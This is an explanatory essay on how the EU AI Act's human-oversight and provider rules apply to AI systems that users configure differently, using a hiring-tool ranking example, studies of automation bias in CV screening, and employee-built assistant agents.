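# Human oversight of AI systems that each user configures differently: cost and feasibility under the EU AI Act

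## What the AI Act asks of human overseers, and what personalisation changes

Under European Union law, human oversight means that people can watch an AI system at work, correct it and stop it. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires this for high-risk AI systems. Article 6 subjects these systems to the Act's strictest requirements, either because of their purpose (ranking job applicants, for example) or because they belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device. Oversight is easiest to picture for a system with one design, assessed before sale and used by every customer in much the same form. But users of many AI systems can now rewrite the instructions, fill the memory, connect new tools or adjust the weights behind a score. After a few months, two people with the same product may have systems that behave quite differently.

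*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research group leader with a personal AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps of its own. The agent sorts her professional mail, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She would gain little from it if she approved every item, but if she only checked the overall pattern now and then, she might learn too late that it had been turning away students who wanted supervision.

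Screening job applicants is a high-risk use under the Act because Annex III lists recruitment, whereas answering mail is not high-risk. Suppose, going beyond the paper's example, that a software company sells a version of the agent that screens applications for research posts. A university gives it to a thousand group leaders, and each tells it what to look for. Someone must then oversee the system, but it is not obvious whether the university has one system or a thousand.

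The law divides the work among several parties. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, defines the provider as whoever builds or commissions an AI system and then markets it or brings it into use under their own name, which here is the software company. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system under its authority, other than for private purposes, which here is the university. The group leader, who configures and operates her copy, is the user, a word the Act does not define. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Commission's original proposal called the deployer the "user", and that the European Parliament proposed the change to avoid confusion with the end user. The overseer is the person the university assigns to monitor the system and to step in, who may be the group leader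 herself or somebody in the personnel office.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires the provider to design and develop a high-risk system, including its interface, so that natural persons can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A second AI system therefore cannot be the overseer, although the text does not prohibit a human overseer from using software to help. Testing before sale cannot replace this oversight, because the duty covers the period of use.

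Paragraph 2 sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It covers use for the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3 ties to ordinary human behaviour and interaction with other systems. The Act does not itself apply this to user configuration, but the inference is fairly direct. A provider that gives a thousand people an empty box for instructions can foresee that some will write careless or unfair ones, and should plan the oversight measures accordingly.

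Under paragraph 3, those measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into a checklist for hiring systems, under which the provider should match each identified risk or misuse scenario with a particular measure. The checklist also covers the stage at which a human comes in, for example after each critical step or only at the end.

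Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
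- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Personalisation affects some of these more than others. A stop button can work the same way whatever a user has written in the instructions, and an overseer can still reject a ranking, but understanding the system and interpreting its output become harder. If one group leader has told her agent to favour applicants who have published in certain journals, that preference becomes a limitation of her copy, and a colleague who doesn't know about it will misread the ranking. Sterz and colleagues criticise the list as a loose collection that is very concrete about the stop button and vague about understanding, and they point out that it never mentions the system's input. This omission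 matters a good deal for a personalised system, because written instructions and stored memories reach a language model as input.

The last paragraph of Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. This is the only rule in Article 14 that sets a number of overseers, and the number applies to each individual output, in this case an identification.

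### What the deployer must do, and from when

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, sets out the duties of the deployer, here the university. The university must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that its staff use the system according to the provider's instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions and keep any automatically generated logs that are under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. As an employer, it must also tell affected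 workers and their representatives before it introduces such a system at the workplace.

The deployer remains free to organise its own resources within these limits. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the Act imposes "only minimal obligations" on deployers to carry out oversight measures. That seems right about the level of detail, but it may understate the force of the first duty, to follow the instructions for use, because that duty covers any oversight the instructions require. If the software company's instructions say that a trained person has to check every change to the screening criteria, the university must arrange those checks. In practice, the provider may decide much of what it will cost the deployer to oversee a thousand configurations.

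These duties do not apply yet. Most high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

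The same amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I for which neither article applies directly, and the Commission is to write corresponding requirements into machinery law. For the remaining products, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit Article 14, but not Article 26, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The legislators also softened the general duty on AI literacy, so employers need not guarantee that any individual has a particular level of knowledge. They did not change the requirement that an overseer have the "necessary competence".

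### Approving decisions and supervising a system

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses a causal test to distinguish approving each decision before it takes effect, which is how people often picture oversight, from supervision. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution, and on the loop if it produces decisions by default and she can prevent, modify or override them. The paper compares the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. If the human falls asleep, a computer that needs her approval to act does nothing, while one that gives her a short time to veto goes ahead, even though the two seem close together on a scale of automation.

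On this account, human oversight is a demanding form of the switch. The overseer must be systematically prepared and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" all day without exercising judgement is therefore in the loop but not overseeing the system. It also follows that an overseer need not take part in every decision. This second consequence is the important one for the university, because if Article 14 required a gate everywhere, the work would grow with every application that a thousand agents screened.

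Baum and Laux make clear that their taxonomy is not an interpretation of the Act's own terms, and it fits one paragraph of Article 14 poorly. The double check on biometric identifications is a form of mandatory approval, yet the legislators put it in the article on human oversight. A safer reading is that Article 14 generally requires the ability to supervise, and that mandatory approval is one measure a provider may choose and, for biometric identification, must provide for.

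Supervision can also happen at different times. An overseer can watch live and intervene at once, review logs periodically and correct future behaviour, or set limits before the system runs. Baum and Laux call the last of these anticipatory and illustrate it with a car's emergency brake. A driver can't correct the brake in the instant it fires, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand has some control over what it will do. Similarly, the group leader who writes rules for her personalised agent may be exercising oversight, even though her rules also create the variation that makes oversight hard.

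In the taxonomy, setting limits counts as supervision rather than ordinary design only if it concerns a live process and a specific context of use, and if the person can inspect the results and revise the limits. Baum and colleagues turn this into a working method. The person in charge writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her. The agent acts within them, and she then reads the record and revises the rules. They regard this as compatible with Article 14 and as a complement to live intervention. They also concede that tidy documents and regular inspections can become a mere show of oversight, and that the method is demanding for a person without support. Their analysis of responsibility covers a single person supervising her own agents, but not oversight shared by several people or run by an institution, so it does not cover the university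 with its thousand group leaders.

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for an overseer to be effective. The first is causal power, a real ability to change the system or its effects, for example through a working stop button. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which a person can lose through exhaustion or monotonous work. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Most of these conditions have counterparts in the Act. Overriding and stopping the system correspond to causal power and self-control, understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access, and Article 26 supports both knowledge and authority. Fitting intentions have little equivalent in the legal text.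 The four conditions come from conceptual analysis and don't specify how much of each is enough, so a court or an authority would still have to judge that case by case.

Personalisation affects at least two of them, epistemic access and intentions. Overseers now also need to know what a particular user has changed, and their intentions can conflict when they are also the user. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people whom the system ranked lower. A manager who had also configured the system would be checking her own choices as well.

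*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on research into automation, argues that the burden of overseeing AI agents now falls almost entirely on their users, who must pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is safe. Repeated requests for permission lead to what the paper calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Where only the user can plausibly watch in real time, Baum and Laux recommend adding independent people at other levels, some to review patterns across many decisions and others to check compliance, though they do not expect this to remove the tension.

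### How a system becomes personal

The Act's definition of an AI system allows for change, since such a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", but it does not distinguish between kinds of change that matter to an overseer. Some changes affect only the output, so the system reaches the same result and takes the same actions but presents them differently. Others alter how the system behaves. The university can tell the two apart in practice by checking whether the change could lead to a different applicant getting the interview.

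| What changes | How it works | Output only, or behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Display settings | The software shows the same result in another language, layout or length | Output only |
| Scoring weights and thresholds | The same model feeds a different formula | Behaviour |
| Written instructions | The model reads the user's text before each task; its parameters stay the same | Either, depending on the text |
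| Memory | The system stores facts and preferences and brings them into later tasks | Usually behaviour, often without a deliberate choice by the user |
| Connected tools | The system gains access to a mailbox, a database or a calendar | Behaviour, including what it can do to others |
| Steering vectors | The software adds stored numbers to the model's internal state while it runs | Either |
| Fine-tuned adapters | Training adds a small set of parameters to the shared model | Usually behaviour |
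| Continued learning | The model's parameters keep changing during use | Behaviour, which can drift from the assessed version |

Steering vectors are probably the least familiar of these. Watson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Choice Vectors*, show how little a user may have to do to obtain one. Their interface presents about ten pairs of statements, such as one that accepts sarcastic humour almost anywhere and one that prefers sincere language, and the user picks the statement she agrees with. To turn a trait into numbers, they prompt the model for two opposite answers, for instance a warm one and a cold one, and average its internal activations at a chosen layer for each. The difference is the steering vector:

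v = average activation (warm) − average activation (cold)

Adding v to the activations at the same layer during later tasks makes the model sound warmer without retraining. In pilot trials with two small language models, this changed the style consistently for a large share of test prompts, although some instructions overrode it.

Watson and colleagues intend to use the same mechanism for warmth and for moral and ethical stances, so an overseer cannot tell from the technique alone whether a change is cosmetic. She also cannot read a vector as she could read a paragraph of instructions. Watson and colleagues also propose storing preferences in a graph, partly so that somebody can audit them. An entry might record that a user prefers honesty over politeness in direct messages. Because the graph is readable, it may be more useful for oversight than the vector.

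Adaptation can also help overseers. They will understand a system better if they can slow it down or make it display more information, and Sterz and colleagues count such adaptability among the things that make oversight more effective. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with methods of verification. Under human agency and oversight, it has reviewers check whether a system lets users adapt its behaviour to their preferences. A provider could therefore present configurability as evidence of compliance even when it makes the overseer's task harder.

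### Four things an overseer could oversee

At the university, "the system" could refer to four different things. The common design is the single version that the software company built and assessed. A configuration is that design as one group leader has set it up, with choices such as her rule about journals, and there are up to a thousand of these. A running copy is a configuration in use, with its current memory and available tools, and one group leader may run several. A single output is one ranking or one rejection. A thousand agents each handling thirty items an hour would produce 30,000 outputs an hour.

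Overseeing only one of these misses something. Someone who examines only the common design will never see the rule about journals. A reviewer who approves that rule in September does not know what the copy has stored in its memory by March. Reading outputs one at a time also falls short, because each declined request in the mail example could look reasonable and only the pattern would be harmful. When people share a system, reconfiguring it can affect several people or departments, which is why *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) says any reconfiguration must be transparent and explainable.

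The AI Act refers to several things a person could oversee, without choosing among them. The duty to design for oversight applies to the design all users share. The requirement that overseers can monitor the system's "operation" suggests running copies, and the power to override "in any particular situation" applies to single outputs. Article 3 defines some seventy terms, but not "configuration". The closest is "substantial modification", which depends on whether a change goes beyond what was foreseen in the provider's initial assessment and does not cover who should oversee the result.

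Articles 14 and 26 require effective oversight of "the high-risk AI system" by "natural persons". They do not distinguish between a system's design and its copies, and apart from the biometric rule they do not specify how many people are needed or whether each configuration or copy needs its own. The 2026 amending regulation does make this distinction when explaining the transitional rules for older systems. It separates the "type and model" of a high-risk system from an "individual unit", and lets further units of an existing type benefit from those rules as long as the design stays the same.

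This silence can be read in two ways. Either one assessed design is one system, which one competent team can oversee for the whole university, or copies that rank the same applicants differently are different systems for any purpose that matters to the applicants. The text seems to support the first reading on the number of overseers, because it sets no number and leaves the deployer free to organise its resources. It is stricter about what overseers must know. A team that understands the shared model but cannot see the rule about journals lacks two of the five abilities in Article 14(4), because it cannot understand the relevant limitations of that copy or interpret its ranking correctly. On this reading, which is an inference from the wording and has not been decided by a court, the university does not need a thousand overseers, but those it has must be able to find out what a user changed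 in any copy whose behaviour has been altered, and must have the time and authority to act on it.

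## Recruiters who each adjust a candidate-ranking system

Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants and gives it to forty recruiters. Each recruiter decides how much weight to give work experience, qualifications and a skills test, and sets a minimum score for the shortlist. Nobody retrains the model or writes code, but one recruiter may interview an applicant whom another rejects. If the law treated each of the forty versions as a new high-risk system, the retailer would need a separate conformity assessment for each one to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

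*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes how such tools typically work. The software extracts structured information from CVs and job descriptions and turns it into lists of numbers. It then scores each applicant, either by calculating how closely the applicant's list matches the job's or by prompting a language model for a recommendation, and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. Personnel staff make the final decision. A recruiter's weights would normally apply at the scoring stage and the cut-off just after it, so an overseer could check the extraction once for all forty versions and would have to check each recruiter's version separately only from the scoring onwards.

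### When a change makes a new system

Article 3(23) of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after a system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

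Those requirements include human oversight as well as accuracy, data quality and logging. A change could therefore be substantial because it left overseers unable to understand the system, even if the rankings were as accurate as before. This is an inference from the Act's structure, but it means that whether a changed system counts as new can depend partly on the oversight duty.

*Recital 128* sets a lower threshold than the definition, which requires an actual effect on compliance. Under the recital, a system counts as new and needs a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" its compliance or its intended purpose changes. The recital's examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture, both much larger changes than a recruiter moving a slider. Recitals explain a law but do not add obligations to it, so the definition should prevail where the two differ.

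Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a deployer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, as long as the system remains high-risk. The retailer would then take on all the obligations the software vendor had before. Article 43, in a paragraph reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a new assessment even if the current deployer just keeps using the modified system. For hiring tools, the provider carries out this assessment internally, without an outside inspection body, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*. That lowers the cost, but no outsider has to examine the forty sets of weights before recruiters use them.

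Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), writing as compliance practitioners in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, report that businesses typically try to avoid becoming providers because of the extra work. They put the possible fines at up to €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue and call the definition of a substantial modification vague.

The vendor still has duties after responsibility moves to a new provider. Since the amendments of July 2026, Article 25 has specified that the vendor must give the new provider, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The vendor stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", which suggests that it could lose that role for one customer's version and keep it for everybody else's. The wording leaves unclear whether the role could move for one recruiter's version but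 not for the other thirty-nine.

The new provider would normally be the retailer, not the recruiter. Article 25 refers to the deployer, and an employed recruiter uses the tool under her employer's authority. The employer provides her account, her applicants and the hiring policy, so her changes to the weights count as the employer's. This is not explicit in the Act, and "other third-party" is broad enough to include an individual in principle. But it would make little sense to expect an employee to draw up technical documentation for a product that belongs to someone else. A self-employed recruiter who buys the tool for her own business, however, is a deployer herself. An employer may also try to disclaim responsibility for a recruiter who bypassed a lock on the settings, but it would have to explain how that happened, since Article 26 obliges it to take measures to ensure that staff follow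 the provider's instructions.

### Five changes to one hiring tool

Schnurr (2026) applies the definition to a very similar case in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, part of a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. In the paper's example, a vendor has assessed a tool for ranking applicants against a defined competency profile for entry-level retail jobs, and the customer then changes the tool in various ways.

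In the clearest case, the personnel department starts using the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records that the model was not trained or validated on, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. The use for promotions alone might be enough, because Schnurr argues that a shift from one use on the Act's high-risk list to another can be presumed substantial.

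Extending the tool to all the retailer's job roles is harder to classify. It still ranks only external applicants and gains no new data or functions, so its purpose expands within a single listed use. Schnurr leaves this open and asks the Commission's AI Office for a threshold. The change is arguably substantial, because Article 3 defines the intended purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use" the provider states. If the vendor's documents describe entry-level shop work, ranking accountants with the same competency profile looks like a different purpose.

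Another variant is routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift the tool's performance across demographic groups. Schnurr also leaves this case open. The Act exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider determined and assessed them in advance, but Recital 128 describes such systems as "automatically adapting". A system may not fit that description if the personnel department chooses the data and starts the retraining itself.

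In a further variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and predictive accuracy changes significantly. The vendor is already the provider, so no roles change, but it may need a new assessment. According to Schnurr, this depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update or the exemption for learning systems covers it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which language models preferred CVs they had generated themselves to CVs of the same quality by people or other models. The bias against human-written CVs ranged from 67% to 82% across major commercial and open-source models. Even if recruiters kept the same weights, a swap could therefore change the underlying scores and move applicants far up or down the ranking, depending on which chatbot helped them write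 their CVs.

The remaining variant is the retailer's situation, in which the personnel department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own configuration interface. Schnurr observes that the risks may shift even though the code and the training data stay the same, but leaves it to official guidance to clarify whether this is a substantial modification or whether a sufficiently broad initial assessment can accommodate it. The department in Schnurr's example makes one change for everybody, and the paper does not discuss what happens when forty recruiters each make a different one.

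Older product law gives some help. The Commission's "Blue Guide", a notice of 2022 on applying EU product rules, contains a test for deciding when a modified product counts as new. As Schnurr reports it, the test has three parts:

- the modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
- the product now poses a different kind of hazard, or a greater risk, under the EU legislation that covers it;
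- somebody makes the product available or, where applicable, puts it into service.

Under a similar test, software updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. After a substantial modification, nobody has to repeat the tests for unchanged aspects. The Blue Guide is soft law and predates the AI Act. It defines a modification as substantial partly by whether it changes a hazard or raises the risk, whereas the definition in Article 3(23) of the Act depends on whether it affects compliance, for better or worse. For a recruiter's weights, the two definitions would usually give the same result, because a weighting that disadvantages older applicants both raises a risk and affects compliance.

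Both tests also depend on what the vendor foresaw. A vendor that builds a slider has foreseen that people will move it, but this doesn't show that it assessed every position. With three criteria whose weights add up to 100% and change in steps of five percentage points, there are 231 possible weightings, and a vendor could run test applications through all of them. With ten criteria there are about ten million, so in practice it would have to limit the ranges and test a sample of the weightings within them.

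A vendor that tests only the two ends of a range can miss a setting in between that excludes a whole group. Suppose the cut-off is 6 out of 10 and there are two groups of applicants. In the first group, half score 10 for experience and 0 on the skills test, and the other half score the reverse. Everyone in the second group scores 7 on both, so they pass at every setting. Half of the first group passes if only experience or only the test counts, but if the two count equally, everyone in that group scores 5 and fails.

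The most defensible reading is that a recruiter's version is not a new system while her weights stay within a range that the vendor described and tested in the initial assessment. Outside that range, it may be a new system if the change affects compliance or the system's purpose. This is an inference from the wording, and a vendor that tested only the default weights but left the sliders free would have a weak argument that it had foreseen the change. Schnurr notes that vendors have a strategic choice, because the scope of the first assessment determines who bears the burden of later ones. A vendor that tests wide ranges does the work once for all its customers, while one that tests narrow ranges leaves each employer to find out whether it has become a provider. The Act does not appear to require an employer that modifies a system to tell the original vendor, so the vendor may never learn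 that its ranges were too narrow.

Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check of whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification, and concedes that this would increase the compliance burden. Small changes can also add up when many users make them at the same time. If thirty of the forty recruiters each give a little more weight to uninterrupted experience, the retailer's hiring may change noticeably even though no single setting looks unusual.

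Schnurr's general advice is to keep routine changes outside the rules on substantial modification, which would benefit companies that build or use configurable systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input. The paper states that these members bear no responsibility for its contents, and it leaves open the variants where a clear answer would have been most convenient for them.

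### What the overseer must know to read a ranking

Even if all forty versions are legally one system, somebody has to oversee the rankings that come out of them. Take a tool with two criteria, each scored from 0 to 100, in which w is the weight that a recruiter gives to experience:

score = w × experience + (1 − w) × skills test

Anna has more experience, and Ben did better on the test.

| Applicant | Experience | Skills test | Score at w = 0.7 | Score at w = 0.3 |
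|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | 60 | 81 | 69 |
| Ben | 65 | 85 | 71 | 79 |

With a cut-off of 75, the recruiter who favours experience would interview only Anna and the one who favours the test would interview only Ben, although neither version has malfunctioned. At w = 0.5 the two applicants tie at 75, and at w = 0.52 Anna leads by one point. An overseer who sees only that Anna came first cannot tell whether she is well ahead or whether a tiny change in w would have put Ben first.

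To interpret a recruiter's ranking correctly, as Article 14(4) in the European Commission's text requires, an overseer has to know the weights and cut-off used to produce it, and how they differ from the vendor's default. The overseer also needs to know what each component score measures. For example, a model that reads a CV and gives it 90 for experience may be scoring years of employment, similarity to the job description or something else. According to the paper that describes the hiring pipeline, vendors who build on another company's model may lack technical information about it, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the result. An overseer could therefore know a recruiter's exact weights without knowing what the weighted scores measure.

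Some limitations come from the weights. If "experience" means years without a gap, a heavy weight on it will tend to count against people who took time off to care for children. The vendor may have found this effect acceptable at the default weight of, say, 20%, but at 70% it could decide who gets an interview. Scores from different versions are also not comparable, so a central team could not reliably rank all applicants by score. An 81 for Anna with one recruiter and a 79 for Ben with the other does not necessarily make Anna the better applicant.

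The cut-off also limits the power to override. An overseer can reverse a ranking she sees, but if the screen shows only the shortlist, she never sees the applicants below the cut-off. The tool should therefore let her view those just below it and, ideally, those whom the default weights would have shortlisted but the recruiter's weights did not. That second list would often be short. The stop function should similarly let an overseer suspend one recruiter's settings without halting all of the retailer's hiring.

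This oversight requires a record of the settings used for each ranking, but the overseer does not have to approve each weighting in advance or sit beside each recruiter. If the software keeps only the current weights and a recruiter changes them on Tuesday, the overseer can no longer interpret Monday's ranking.

### Whether people correct a biased recommendation

Under Article 14(4), overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well people resist it when hiring advice is racially biased. They analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people in the United States.

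In each task, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four applicants were similarly well qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked that person. In the remaining trials, participants had to choose two applicants from one group and one from the other, so their choices showed which group they favoured. Participants first worked without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked such CVs, and they also tested the same bias in the opposite direction.

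For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, the choices came out as follows.

| AI recommendation | Share of AI recommendations favouring white applicants | Probability that participants chose mostly white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
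| Moderate bias against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, participants treated the groups about equally, but with moderately biased advice they reproduced the bias almost exactly. They resisted severe bias slightly. The pattern for low-status jobs was broadly similar, though not every difference was statistically significant. Previous hiring experience did not help explain who followed the advice. A low opinion of the advice also gave people little protection from its bias. When the recommendations were severely biased against white applicants, participants who rated them as poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer white applicants for high-status jobs.

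The design probably made the advice easy to follow. With four similar applicants for three places, participants could use a recommendation to break the tie without choosing a worse applicant. The study does not show that people would reject a clearly better applicant on a machine's advice. The participants were online volunteers rather than professional recruiters, all the applicants had men's names, and the advice was a yes or no instead of a score. Even so, bias among similar applicants is the kind that a human check most needs to catch, because no single decision looks wrong.

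An implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link social groups with ideas such as high status, may be a modest remedy. Participants who took one before screening the CVs followed racial stereotypes up to 13% less in their choices, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. This finding is a reason to prefer interfaces that make a skew visible over general reminders to be careful.

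*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used a real recruitment platform to compare recruiters who searched a CV database by hand, an AI that matched candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those of the AI alone, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. This is consistent with the laboratory study, in which people also chose evenly until they saw biased advice. Together, the two studies suggest that an overseer should have more than a minute per CV and perhaps should look at some applicants before seeing the tool's rankings.

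Ignoring the AI's advice also has a downside. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from CVs. The experiments measured interview success, not fairness, so a tool could do well on this measure and still be biased. But an employer with results like these will not want overseers who reject the AI's advice on principle.

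None of the participants in Wilson's experiment had chosen the AI's settings, so we can only infer what happens when the overseer is also the recruiter who set the weights. She has the advantage of knowing what the weights are and why she chose them, but a ranking that follows her own priorities will seldom seem wrong to her. If she adjusted the weights until the applicants she liked came out on top, her agreement with the ranking is no check on it. *Better Together* also lists a 2018 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey whose title reports that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. If that holds for recruiters, letting them set the weights will make them more willing to rely on the tool, whether or not it has become more reliable.

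A recruiter can reasonably remain the first person to review her own rankings, since she knows the job and the applicants. But someone who did not choose the weights should also review the settings and which candidates get through under them. That person need not reread every CV and could review several recruiters, concentrating on those whose weights differ most from the default or whose shortlists have changed most as a result.

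Testing for a skew by ethnic origin or disability requires sensitive data, which employers have often been wary of using. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 added an Article 4a to the AI Act that lets deployers of high-risk systems process such data, as an exception, to detect and correct bias. The employer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, delete the data afterwards and keep other parties from seeing it, which could make it difficult to hand the test to an outside reviewer. The article does not require employers to run the test. A recruiter who shortlists eight people a month also makes too few decisions for anyone to separate bias from chance. The retailer would have to pool recruiters with similar weights, or run one large set of past applications through each person's settings and compare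 who makes the shortlist.

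## Employees who each set up a general-purpose assistant

The retailer's ranking tool was a high-risk system from the day the retailer bought it. With a general-purpose assistant, whether the high-risk rules apply may depend on the task an employee gives it. Suppose an engineering firm gives its 2,000 employees an assistant with an agent builder, which lets anyone write instructions, connect a mailbox or a folder, and share the resulting agent with colleagues. Most of these agents summarise meetings or tidy spreadsheets. But one department head has told her mail-sorting agent to put the strongest job applications at the top. A team leader's agent summarises project messages, and its memory has slowly filled with notes on who missed which deadline. When he asks it to help with the annual appraisals, it assesses each colleague.

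Neither employee meant to set up a personnel system. But the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act include both recruitment and the evaluation of workers' performance and behaviour, so the firm has to work out whether it now runs high-risk systems and which company is responsible for them as the provider.

### Who becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer or other third party takes on the provider's obligations if it changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The provision covers systems already on the market or in service that have not been classified as high-risk, expressly including general-purpose systems. It requires only this change of purpose, not a substantial modification, so the department head's one added line could be enough. As with the recruiters' weights, the employer would normally become the provider, not the employee.

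Whether an employee has changed the assistant's purpose depends on its original purpose, which the Act defines by the vendor's own documents and sales material. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, covers broadly marketed systems. If a vendor presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system will be high-risk. This applies particularly where the system is capable of such uses and the vendor could reasonably foresee them. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or product positioning promote it. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the material.

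Suppose the vendor's website shows the assistant comparing CVs while its terms of service prohibit recruitment. On the Commission's reading, the assistant was already high-risk before the department head wrote her instruction. She has not given it a new purpose, so the firm remains a deployer, and the vendor should have carried out a conformity assessment. If the vendor had excluded recruitment clearly and everywhere, her instruction would create a new purpose and the firm would become the provider. The same instruction can therefore place the heavier duties on either company, depending on marketing material that the department head has probably never read. This is an inference from combining the two rules, and the Commission's draft does not work through such a case.

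Even if the firm is only a deployer, it may have no proper instructions to follow. A vendor that wrongly believes its assistant is not high-risk will have written no oversight measures for recruitment.

*EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, finds that the Commission's draft largely confirms the usual view that whoever directs a high-risk use carries the burden. It also finds that paragraph 12 effectively creates a presumption against broadly marketed assistants. These findings conflict somewhat, because the presumption puts the provider's duties on the vendor even when a customer chose the use. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the paragraph a very significant expansion that could bring both providers and deployers of chatbots and agentic systems under the high-risk requirements.

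The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In May 2026, the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with more detail on when a customer becomes a provider.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company selling a platform for building agents cannot predict what its customers will build. The vendor can exclude uses such as employment and credit, both by contract and technically, or it can design the platform for the most demanding use it can reasonably foresee. For the engineering firm, a technical exclusion is the safer option if it works, because the firm will not accidentally become a provider through an assistant that cannot rank applicants.

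### When a person makes the final decision

According to the European Commission, the department head does not make the system lower-risk by reading the applications herself and using the agent's ranking only as a starting point. Human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so adding a person cannot take a system out of that class.

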